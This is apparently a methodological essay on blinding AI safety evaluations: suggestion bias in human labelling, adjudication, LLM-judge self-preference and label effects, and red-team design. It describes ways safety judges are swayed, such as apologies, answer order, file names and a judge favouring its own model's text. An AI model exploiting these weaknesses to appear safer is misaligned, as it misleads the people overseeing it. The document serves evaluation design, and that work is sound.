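To save time, teams often have a language model propose labels and ask people to check them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how this affects the labels. In its preregistered experiment, 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations. In the main part, annotators labelled 200 excerpts from community discussions in New York about vaccination and support during the Covid-19 pandemic, picking whichever of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it.

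The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw a list of GPT-4's labels under the heading "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list with a note that the tags came from AI. For a fourth group, the form already had GPT-4's labels highlighted. Nobody took part in more than one condition.

The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of annotators applied rose from 40% when they saw no suggestions to between 81% and 87% when they did, depending on how the form presented the suggestions. The share that all five annotators applied rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the form had highlighted the labels in advance. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent these increases.

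Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the human labels using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that the humans also chose) and recall (the share of the human labels that the model also chose) into a number between 0 and 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against those of annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.1, an openly available model, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

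The suggestions also changed what annotators found. The control group found one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19. Annotators who saw suggestions also felt more confident, but they did not work faster. They took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for the control group, although they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality. Carelessness does not obviously explain these results, because the failure rate on simple comprehension checks was about 12% and did not differ significantly between conditions.

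These annotators were crowdworkers, who may be easier to sway than specialists. The task was subjective, with several plausible answers for many excerpts, and had nothing to do with safety. Reviewers would probably resist a suggestion that a plainly dangerous output is safe. The experiment also had no answer key independent of the crowd, so it doesn't show whether the assisted labels were worse. GPT-4's suggestions may have included some themes that people had overlooked. But a model's score against labels it helped to write is not comparable with its score against independent labels, and a safety evaluation that reports the first kind of score could greatly overstate the accuracy of a filter or judge.

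Taking the suggestions from a different model may not solve the problem. Llama's labels scored 0.62 against GPT-4's, well above either model's score against the unassisted annotators. If models resemble each other more than they resemble people, suggestions from one will tend to raise the other's score.

Shared suggestions also make kappa a less reliable check on quality, because they can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. In the earlier example, two reviewers labelled 200 outputs with a kappa of 0.57. They disagreed on 30 outputs, and exactly one reviewer was right on each. Suppose both reviewers see the same suggested labels and accept them on 20 of the 30. Ten of these suggestions are "unsafe" and ten are "safe", and half of the 20 are correct. Both reviewers are then right on 10 outputs and wrong on the other 10, so 20 of their 40 labels are correct, as before. But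 they now agree on 190 outputs instead of 170. If each reviewer marks 5 of the 10 outputs still in dispute as unsafe, each marks 45 outputs unsafe in total and kappa is 0.86.

Kappa would be 0.86 whether the suggestions were right on all 20 outputs or wrong on all 20, provided the mix of suggestions stayed the same. Kappa measures agreement between reviewers, and it is evidence of accuracy only if they had no common source of error, which the shared suggestion is. The 10 outputs on which both reviewers are now wrong also no longer count as disagreements, so they never reach an adjudicator.

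The problem also occurs in tasks that have a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, while bonus payments made no consistent difference. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions, which suggests that both verdicts on a safety label should take the same effort. If a form demands a written justification only for "unsafe", a tired reviewer has a reason to choose "safe".

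A team that still wants people to see a model's assessment can show it after they have made their own. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators wrote their own marking criteria and graded an answer before the interface showed them the automated criteria and scores.

### Legitimate disagreement

Many researchers who study subjective labelling dispute the idea that disagreement between raters is a fault. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) gives the example of a user who proposes looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot that cheerfully promises to wait for the user's return. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe and 35 called it safe. 70% of Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Each group had only about two dozen members, so the percentages are rough. Still, it would be odd to say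 that the minority in either group had made a clerical error, since a rater who knows the history behind the phrase may see a harm that another misses.

Majority voting discards the information in labellers' disagreements. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites research in which people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets drew on their experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. Such people are scarce on crowdwork platforms, so a majority vote would usually override their labels. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which introduced the conversations that Oesterling and colleagues later analysed, reports that a more diverse pool of raters disagreed much more, and concludes that this challenges the idea of a single "gold" label.

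Much of the disagreement between reviewers can come from people missing errors. If all disagreement were treated as legitimate, a developer could dismiss any unwelcome label as one opinion among several. Cecil and Freedman had a mixed group of medical professionals, students and AI researchers check chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases for errors, and sent disputed passages to medical experts. When a first reviewer and an expert disagreed, the expert had nearly always found an error that the first reviewer had not marked. Measured against reference labels that included the experts' decisions, a single first reviewer found only 21% of the erroneous passages. Most of these reviewers had overlooked a wrong phrase in a long and mostly correct answer, rather than taken a different view of the medicine.

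Adjudicators therefore need some way to tell a different judgement from a mistake. *Humans Hallucinate Too* (Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a working definition for tasks such as labelling emotions, in which a label is reasonable if someone who would have chosen a different one can still accept some line of reasoning for it as valid. In the cleaning-products example, "unsafe, because the answer names the two products" and "safe, because the answer warns against mixing them" both pass this test, but "safe, because the answer contains no chemicals" fails. The test relies on adjudicators being fair to views they do not hold, which is another reason to keep them from knowing which model benefits.

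Oesterling and colleagues argue that the remedy for a disagreement between reviewers should depend on its cause. If a reviewer misunderstood the task, the team should retrain them and correct the label. If the policy is unclear, somebody has to clarify it, and the team then has to relabel blind every output the new rule affects. If reviewers understand a clear policy but hold different values, more training will not help, and the team has to decide openly how to represent both views. They admit that the last two causes are hard to separate, since clarifying a rule about "offensive" language usually means choosing whose definition of offensive to use.

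The labelling form can also let reviewers select more than one label when they are unsure. According to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), forcing raters to choose a single label when several are defensible leads to underestimates of how common a property such as toxicity is, compared with letting them select every label they consider reasonable. If a reviewer ticks both "safe" and "unsafe", the team learns that both seemed reasonable, which a forced choice would hide.

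The final result can then be a range. Suppose reviewers agree that 22 of the old model's 100 outputs are unsafe and reasonably disagree about 5, while the new model has 14 unsafe outputs and 6 disputed ones out of 100. The unsafe rate is then 22% to 27% for the old model and 14% to 20% for the new one, so the new model has fewer unsafe outputs in this sample regardless of how the disputed cases are decided. If reviewers had agreed on only 17 unsafe outputs for the old model, its range would be 17% to 22%. The two ranges would overlap, and the comparison would depend on the disputed cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* develops more formal bounds on the same principle. If a launch decision needs a single number, the team should set the rule for counting disputed outputs before unblinding.

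### Adjudication with the source hidden

Adjudication turns several labels into one. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) lists common methods, including a majority vote, a human who breaks ties, and a human who reviews items individually. A vote cannot settle a disagreement between two reviewers, so a third person usually decides.

The adjudicator should work under the same restrictions as the reviewers. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, 823 of 2,598 responses went to an adjudicator, who saw the material in the same stages as the original annotators. The adjudicator for *What Does Activation Steering Control?* was one of the study's authors and had an interest in the result, but did not know the model, the experimental condition or the automated score. This adjudicator handled only the 17 responses on which the annotators' scores differed by at least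 three points on a scale from 0 to 10.

The adjudicator, like the reviewers, should record a verdict first, and only then see both reviewers' reasons, without names and in random order. Cecil and Freedman used a version of this with their medical experts, who judged each passage before reading comments from earlier human reviewers and an LLM judge. Some experts who had seen no error at first found one after reading the comments. The comments may have pointed them to real errors, but Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive comment can also be wrong.

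Discussion between the reviewers is the main alternative. For *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark of safety in AI tutoring, annotators in the first two stages discussed their disagreements, and a senior researcher settled any they could not resolve. Discussion can quickly expose a misreading, but it also reveals who holds which opinion, and the more confident or senior person may prevail for that reason alone. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that deliberation depends on whether participants know how to argue effectively and collaborate. Discussion suits the pilot, where the aim is to improve the rubric, more than the final labelling.

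If only disputed outputs go to the adjudicator, mistakes that all the reviewers make go uncorrected. Of the 834 passages in Cecil and Freedman's adjudication pool, 389 were there only because the LLM judge had flagged a possible error where every first reviewer had found none. When the reference labels included only passages on which all first reviewers agreed, the judge's precision was 2%. With the experts' decisions added, it was 90%. The 90% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the judge had helped to choose the passages and the experts had read its comments.

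A safeguard that takes less work is to mix some outputs on which reviewers agreed, unmarked, into the adjudicator's batch. In the 200-output example, the adjudicator might get the 30 disputed outputs and a random 40 of the 170 agreed ones. If the adjudicator rejects the agreed label on 4 of the 40, we would expect them to reject about 17 of the full 170, though with so small a sample the true number could be more than twice that. Mixing also keeps the adjudicator from knowing that a particular output is disputed, which would hint that somebody thought it unsafe.

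Adjudicators are fallible too. The medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's study disagreed on 19% of the passages that two of them saw, and a separate group of professional fact-checkers disagreed on 33%. In 12% of their initial judgements, the experts said they needed more research. It is best to treat the adjudicated label as one more careful opinion, and so to keep the original labels beside it in the file, as *Dead text or binding clause?* did.

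After the adjudicated labels are locked, the key holder releases the key. The analyst runs the planned comparison twice, once with the reviewers' original labels and once with the adjudicated ones. If the new model looks safer only with the adjudicated labels, readers should know that the result depends on the adjudicator's decisions.

### Ratings that follow the description

Blinding is worthwhile only if knowing the model's identity would have changed the labels. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) come close to testing this in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They assigned each of 162 participants one of six language models from the GPT and Claude families. Each participant first read a page that named a model and gave it scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. A third read an accurate page, a third read about a stronger model than the one they would use, and the rest read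 about a weaker one. Everyone then worked with their assigned model on an image, a job-related message and a set of humorous acronyms.

The description people read affected how they rated the model. Before use, those who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. Working with the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 scored against a rubric, depended on which model people had actually used (standardised coefficient 0.44, p = 0.0006), while the description had no detectable effect (0.14, p = 0.28). How much participants' opinions of the model changed was unrelated to the quality of their work, but depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it.

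The quality scores were noisy. GPT-5's scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about as well as the human raters' scores did with each other, so a small effect of the description on quality could have gone undetected. Participants also gave an overall impression of a model they had used themselves, which is a looser judgement than deciding whether a stored output breaks a written rule. Expectations should influence labels less when raters apply a safety rubric, though nobody seems to have measured how much less.

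Experiments that change only the label on a text also find that people favour writing they believe is human. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), labelling a text as human-written rather than AI-written shifted people's evaluations of literary style by 13.7 percentage points in favour of the supposed human. Raters in *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) preferred texts labelled "Human Generated" even when the researchers had swapped the labels so that those texts were actually written by an AI.

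Morabito and colleagues recommend that any evaluation based on users' judgements should either hide the model's identity or measure what users expected. They add that hiding it works only if people cannot infer it from the output. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of physicians and ChatGPT on questions about medication, the expert evaluators reliably identified ChatGPT's answers despite formal blinding. The mental health clinicians in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* guessed authorship at about chance level, but they rated answers higher when they believed an expert had written them. That belief may have biased their ratings, or they may have credited answers to an expert because they already liked them.

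No published experiment seems to have had experts label the safety of the same AI outputs with and without knowing the source. The nearest is a hospital study by Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*. Five physicians put questions about difficult cases to three language models and rated the answers, knowing which model had written each. Later they rated answers to new questions without knowing the source. The median rating of the models' answers was 4 out of 5 both times (p = 0.90). But the physicians rated satisfaction, and the study explicitly did not assess patient safety. Blinding was also only one of several changes between the stages, since the questions differed and the physicians had run the queries themselves in the first stage. The researchers calculated that, if ratings varied widely, the study could reliably detect only differences of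 about half a point or more.

In *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, five gynaecologists, blinded to the models' names, rated 90 coded responses about human papillomavirus infection for safety and potential harm. To measure the effect of blinding, researchers would need a second set of ratings of the same responses with the models' names visible. They could randomise whether the name appears for each expert and each response. If knowing the name lowered the share of "unsafe" labels from 20% to 15%, a study would need about 900 labels in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming independent labels. Having experts judge the same outputs in both conditions could reduce that number.

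## Using language models as judges without revealing the answer

An LLM judge can label in an afternoon what a team of people would need weeks to read. It is also easier to blind in one respect. A human reviewer may have heard from a colleague which model is about to launch, whereas a judge has only its training and its prompt, and the team controls the prompt. But the outputs can reveal which model wrote them, and several experiments suggest that judges favour their own model's writing even when the prompt does not name the model.

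### What goes into the prompt

A judge's prompt usually has four parts: a role, the item, the rubric and a required format for the verdict. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) told nine models to act as expert medical evaluators. Each prompt contained five answers to one clinical question and the definitions of "correct", "incorrect" and "abstain" that a panel of ten physicians had used. The researchers told the models to judge each answer separately and restricted their output to the permitted labels. Other researchers ask a judge to pick the better of two responses or to rank a longer list. In a safety evaluation, the item would be the user's request and the model's output, and the rubric would be the written policy.

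A script normally fills in parts of the judge's prompt from stored records, and known answers get in when the script copies more of a record than the judge needs. A header may contain the model's name, or an output may have a file name such as "new_model_run3". A pipeline in which a model reviews its own work may introduce the text as "your previous answer". Some prompts include the score the organisers expect.

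Reference answers are harder to withhold, because a judge marking answers about drug doses, for example, may need the correct dose. But if one of the models being compared wrote the reference answer, that model's outputs will probably resemble it most, and the judge may reward the resemblance. The prompt should never include a reference label, because the label is the verdict the judge is supposed to reach.

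### Experiments that change only the label

To measure how much a label matters, researchers keep the text fixed and change only what the prompt says about it. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. After each pair they added an invented statement about the source, for example that a human had written the first text and a language model the second. Then they swapped the two statements and asked again. Their measure is

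shift = (share of pairs where the judge picks the first text, labelled human) − (share where it picks the first text, labelled LLM)

A judge that ignores the labels has a shift of zero. For stories, the six judges had shifts of 7 to 45 percentage points in favour of the supposed human. The effect was smaller for factual answers, where GPT-4o's shift was 6 points, compared with 16 for stories. A label that claimed expertise had a stronger effect on GPT-4o, whose shift was 18 points when the labels were "human expert" and "unknown source", and 7 points when they were "human" and "unknown source". *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by three of the same researchers that found the same order of preference: expert, human, LLM, unknown.

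Each judge also had to explain its choice, so Marioriyad and colleagues could count how often the explanations mentioned the label. The human and LLM labels were mentioned in between 0% and 2% of explanations, so a team that checked for bias by reading them would have missed this one almost entirely. Explanations that do mention a label are not much more informative. When the researchers labelled factual answers as old or recent, one judge, Qwen3-235B, mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations and still had a shift of 32 points. When they labelled the authors as Black or White, it mentioned ethnicity in 46% of explanations but had a shift of only 3 points. The judges are older models and each comparison used only 100 pairs, so the smallest shifts may be noise.

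Chae and colleagues tested the effect of labels that indicate only whether the judge produced the item. They wanted items without a writing style, so they had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, and repeat the task 30 times. The same models then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. For the labelled test, the researchers paired a judge's own selection with another model's that the judge had scored about equally without labels. They presented each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half the labels were false.

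The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true source made no detectable difference (0.02 points, p = 0.69). All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six judges gave higher scores under the "own" label and lower scores under the "other" label. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, raised its scores by 0.30 points under the "own" label and lowered them by 0.34 under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores under the "other" label.

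Choosing story elements is very different from judging safety, but the label effect also appeared in a second test, on research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so a label's effect can depend on what the judge is asked to score.

The answer can also leak through something as ordinary as a file name. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three language models to score the writing in four documents he had written, from 0 to 10. The file name was either neutral or attributed the document to a person called Sergey or Chen, or to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He collected 152 scores for each combination of document, judge and file name, 10,944 in all. Compared with the neutral name and "Sergey", names of AI systems lowered the average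 score by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, and raised it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

File names had larger effects on single documents than these averages suggest. Sonnet's average scores for the same text differed by up to 0.85 points between two file names, or 44% of the gap between its highest and lowest document averages. Sonnet scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own family's name than under a rival's, but scored part of a book 0.56 points lower. The average difference across the four documents was −0.10, so a team that looked only at the average could miss these effects. In a follow-up with 90 AI-written texts, the label effect again varied substantially from text to text, and for Sonnet the varying part was larger than the constant part.

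The service Popov used cut off file names, so he put them in the prompt as text. In a small check with one document, adding Claude's name raised Sonnet's score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the name was in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when he uploaded a file. The software around the model also differed, so the check doesn't isolate the cause, but it suggests that teams should test for label effects in the same setup they use for the evaluation.

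### Measuring self-preference

A judge that scores its own outputs highly may simply belong to a good model. To separate the two, Philipp and colleagues compared different judges' scores for the same output. Self-preference is the average of this paired difference over all the outputs that the judge's own model wrote:

self-preference = mean of (judge's score for its own output − mean score for that output from judges of other families)

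Five of the nine judges had also written answers to the 3,800 clinical questions. Judges from other families (model lines such as GPT or Qwen) marked the same answers, so answer quality cancels out when the marks are compared. Four of the five marked their own answers correct more often than the outside judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The fifth, a small Qwen model, marked its own answers correct 4.4 points less often. Judges also tended to favour related models. In five of six comparisons, a judge marked answers from another model in its family correct 4.0 to 11.5 points more often than outside judges did.

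This measure can't distinguish a judge that favours its own outputs from one that is lenient with all models. Suppose a judge passes 90% of its own model's outputs as safe, while judges from other families pass 80% of the same outputs. Its measured self-preference is 10 points. If it also passes 88% of the other models' outputs, where the outside judges pass 80%, then 8 of the 10 points are general leniency and only 2 are specific to its own outputs. Both numbers are worth reporting. Philipp and colleagues don't subtract general leniency, so it may account for part of what they found.

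Ranking avoids this problem, since a judge cannot put every answer first. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models from four families answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without names and in random order. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the other seven. This differs slightly from the definition above, because the other seven include one model from the same family.

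On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). All eight favoured themselves, by amounts ranging from 0.32 positions for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The choice of measure matters. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Counting wins would also mislead. Claude Opus 5 put its own answer ahead of competitors 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked Opus first overall. Qwen 3.5 122B put its own answer ahead only 30.2% of the time, yet still ranked its answers 0.73 positions higher than the other judges did.

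The effect was almost unchanged, at 1.26 positions, when the judges ranked on overall quality without a rubric. It was about half as large when they ranked simulated patient consultations, ranging from 0.53 to 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation they read.

### Why hiding the names changed so little

Ansari and colleagues then repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions, labelling every answer with the name of its model. Self-preference on these questions was 1.240 positions with names hidden, and it fell by 0.094 (interval 0.040 to 0.148) when names were shown. If names caused self-preference, it should have risen.

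Chae and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite pattern. Without labels, seven of their ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The difference fell to 0.003 points once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. With those two included, the adjusted difference was 0.18 points, but self-preference was not significant in a model that let the effect vary between judges. Adding labels clearly changed the scores.

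The most likely explanation is that the two studies gave judges different kinds of text. A medical answer of several paragraphs has a characteristic vocabulary, layout and way of reasoning, so a judge can respond to its own model's style with or without a name attached, and the name adds little. Chae and colleagues' selections consisted of sentences written by someone else, so the label was the only obvious sign of who had made them. Some trace of the source remained, because a simple statistical classifier that compared selections identified the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. But the judges apparently did not pick up this pattern, or did not favour it.

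Popov's follow-up study supports this explanation, because it measured both effects on the same prose. Three model families wrote the 90 texts, and the same three judges scored them under various file names:

| Judge | Extra points for its own family's texts under a neutral file name | Extra points when those texts carried its own family's name instead of a rival's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
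| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

For the two judges that favoured their own family, the text itself had a much larger effect than the name. Sonnet marked its own family's texts down, so self-preference is not universal.

Still, nobody has tested the explanation directly. The two studies also differed in their tasks, in whether the judges ranked or scored, and in whether the labels used model names or the words "your own selection". Ansari and colleagues showed only true names, while half of Chae and colleagues' labels were false. A direct test would put false names on the medical answers, or rewrite them all in one style and measure how much self-preference remained.

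Researchers also disagree about why judges favour their own model's writing. Chae and colleagues describe two earlier proposals. In one, judges that are better at recognising their own text favour it more. In the other, judges favour any text that they find predictable, and their own model's text is usually the most predictable. They also cite Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. Self-preference could also arise because judge and author have learned the same errors. A model that has learned a wrong dose will write it in an answer and then approve it as a judge, even without recognising the answer as its own. Ansari and colleagues had not completed their blinded review by physicians, so their results do not show whether the other judges' rankings were more accurate.

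Under each of these explanations, removing names from a safety evaluation prevents the label effects and takes almost no effort, but it does little about a judge's preference for its own model's writing. A team can avoid that preference only by choosing a different judge.

### An expected score in the prompt

The most direct way to reveal the answer to a judge is to give it the expected score. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, found that their own prompt had done this. They had shown nine models still frames from animations in which triangles appear to coax or mock each other, and asked for descriptions. Three LLM judges scored how far each description attributed intentions to the triangles, from 0 to 5. The study then compared the results with published averages for human groups, but this comparison was partly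 circular because the judges' prompt contained an "expected score range" taken from those same averages. For the animations about intentions, the range was 4 to 5.

The researchers removed this range and had the same judges score the same stored descriptions again. They had run the test with two image formats, with and without numbers on the frames:

| | With the expected range | Without it |
|---|---|---|
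| Mean score, unnumbered frames | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| Mean score, numbered frames | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Median score, both formats | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The expected range had raised the mean scores by 0.08 and 0.15 points. This error had biased the results against the study's conclusion that models attribute less intention than most adults do. The human group closest to the models' average stayed the same.

Expected scores may still bias judges in other evaluations. The range given here was far above what the descriptions deserved, and a judge may find it easier to disregard an implausible expectation than one that would settle a close call. The judges also still had a detailed rubric and a summary of what each animation was meant to show. Zhang and colleagues' method is a useful precedent. They had kept the outputs, so they could remove one line from the prompt, run the judges again and report both sets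 of results.

### Surface features that sway safety judges

Even when the prompt contains no known answers, a comparison between models can be biased if judges react to features unrelated to harm and one model's outputs have more of those features. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this with 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of outputs about topics such as misinformation and self-harm. In one test, they paired an output with a copy that differed only in a surface feature, such as an apology at the start. The two were equally safe, so the judge should have declared a tie.

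Most judges called the copy with the apology safer than the original. Across the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy over the original by a margin of 97 percentage points. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference. Some judges were less likely to choose an output with an invented citation, and a friendly closing offer of help made little difference to most.

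In a second test, closer to normal use, the researchers compared outputs from two different models, added the feature to one model's outputs and measured how far its win rate moved. Apologies now shifted the win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Changing the order of the two outputs shifted it by up to 29 points with Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured whichever output came second. Rewriting an output at greater length without changing its meaning moved the win rate by no more than about 2 points. Ansari and colleagues found that longer medical answers ranked higher, but those answers may also have contained more information.

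If a developer trained a new chatbot to apologise before answering sensitive questions and changed nothing else, a judge that associates apologies with safety would rate it as safer. Hiding the chatbot's name from the judge would not prevent this.

Agreement with human labels, which ranged from 62% to 71%, did not identify the robust judges. Larger models agreed with people more often than smaller ones but weren't consistently less sensitive to surface features. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe outputs in a human-labelled set contain an apology, a judge can score well on that set by looking for apologies. A validation set therefore needs harmful outputs that apologise and harmless ones that don't. The judges in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. A team can check its own judge by repeating the identical-copy test with a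 few hundred stored outputs.

### Running a blinded judge

The first step is to strip metadata. The script should build each prompt from a short list of permitted fields, normally the request, the output, the policy and any context the verdict requires. Every item gets a random identifier or the same neutral file name. The team then reads several complete prompts as the judge will receive them, because templates and software can add unintended text. The team can also apply Ahmed and Abbas's swap test to the prompt by changing the model's name in the stored record and checking that the prompt stays identical.

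When a judge compares two outputs, it should see each pair in both orders. Suppose that in 100 pairs, a judge prefers the new model's output in 40 and the old model's in 30 regardless of order, and picks whichever output comes first in the other 30. The new model would win 70 to 30 if its output always came first, but lose 40 to 60 if it always came second. The team should report 40 wins for the new model, 30 for the old model, and 30 undecided pairs. For longer lists, the team can shuffle the order separately for every judge and question, as Ansari and colleagues did.

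A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran each judge twice at the setting that is supposed to make outputs repeatable, and GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts. Repeating the same test a few times shows how much of the difference between two answer orders or two prompts is ordinary variation.

The judges should come from model families that did not write any of the outputs. This applies even when a developer compares two versions of its own chatbot, since a judge built on the newer version would be ranking its own writing against its predecessor's. Using several outside judges helps if their biases differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three judges by majority vote, including two that favoured opposite positions. This panel was more robust than most single judges, though apologies and position still affected its verdicts. Evaluators should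 also report each judge's results separately. Zhang and colleagues removed the 60 of their 324 scores in which judge and model shared a family, and the medians did not change, but a median on a scale of whole numbers can stay the same when the mean changes.

Finally, people label a random sample of each model's outputs without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict, since seeing the verdict would bias their labels towards it. The sample has to be random because LLM judges are poor at reporting their own uncertainty, so people who check only the outputs a judge marks "cannot judge" will miss most of its errors. In Philipp and colleagues' study, the typical physician declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest, whereas seven of the nine LLM judges declined no more than about 0.5% overall.

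The team can then use the sample to correct the judge's result:

corrected unsafe rate = judge's rate on all outputs + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge marks 12% of the new model's 5,000 outputs as unsafe. People then label a random sample of 200 of the 5,000. They mark 14 as unsafe that the judge marked safe, and 2 as safe that the judge marked unsafe. People therefore mark 12 more outputs as unsafe than the judge does, which is 6% of the sample. Adding 6 percentage points to the judge's 12% gives a corrected rate of 18%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 22%. The old model needs its own sample and correction, because a judge influenced by style may make different errors on each model's outputs.

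## Setting up an independent red team

Reviewers and LLM judges can label only the outputs they receive, and a random sample of conversations may contain none of the rare failures that would do the most harm. A red team goes looking for those failures. Before it starts, its organisers have to decide what question it should answer, who recruits and pays it, what expertise it needs, how much of the system it can see, how long it has, what counts as a success, who grades the attempts and who may publish the results. A developer can use its own staff, hire an outside team or invite the public, and each option tends to settle these choices differently:

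| Choice | Internal team | Contracted team | Public event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The developer sets it and can change it midway | The contract sets it | The organisers set it, usually broadly |
| Recruitment and pay | Salaried staff | Outsiders, usually paid by the developer | Volunteers, or people competing for prizes |
| Expertise | Knows the system best | Specialists in chosen fields | Varied backgrounds, fewer specialists |
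| Access | Earliest and deepest | Whatever the contract allows | Usually a finished product |
| Time | Months, if the launch date permits | Days to weeks | Hours to days |
| Success | A breach of the developer's policy | A rubric agreed beforehand | A simple scoring rule |
| Grading | Colleagues with the same employer | The team or its client, unless the contract names someone else | Organisers or volunteers, with many entries to judge |
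| Publication | The developer decides | The contract decides | The organisers decide, often with more freedom |

### The question and the people

A red team needs a more specific question than "Is the new chatbot safe?" *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI plans these exercises. Ideally, each area of testing comes with questions about what could go wrong, for whom, and through whose actions. For a health chatbot, one question might be whether a worried parent could get it to recommend a dangerous dose of a common painkiller with every safeguard switched on. To answer that, the team would need a pharmacist, access to the finished product, and a threshold in milligrams for what counts as a dangerous dose.

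OpenAI's staff generally choose the first areas to test, because they know the early results and what the model should be able to do. Outside experts then narrow or widen the list. Starting from the staff's list saves time, but it lets people who know the expected answer decide where the team looks. The organisers could reserve perhaps a quarter of the schedule for areas that the outside team picks.

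Ahmad and colleagues say that independent experts strengthen trust by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest, but hiring outsiders doesn't remove those conflicts. A contractor who hopes to be rehired has a reason not to embarrass the client, and one paid by the number of findings has a reason to inflate that number. A flat fee removes only the second incentive. Outside testers also get early access to a model, which Ahmad and colleagues note could give them an unfair advantage in research or business.

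Repeat contracts also have advantages. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI had worked with them over many launches, so it argues that they did not have to start from scratch. But a team that knows the system well may keep searching where it found flaws last time. Adding a new team to the returning ones would show whether this is happening.

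Whoever recruits the team also has to vet its members. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, The Next Web describes a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on roughly 50,000 people who had access to models without bioweapon filters. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors had no screening that could have stopped a dangerous applicant. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and a red-teaming role would have been enough to get access to the unfiltered models.

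The expertise a red team needs depends on the question it is testing. For GPT-4, OpenAI wanted people who knew the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For DALL-E 3, which generates images, it gave more weight to experience with misinformation and bias. Ahmad and colleagues warn that as models improve, testers will need to know more to recognise a dangerous answer. They also recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support, because the work means thinking like an adversary and reading harmful material.

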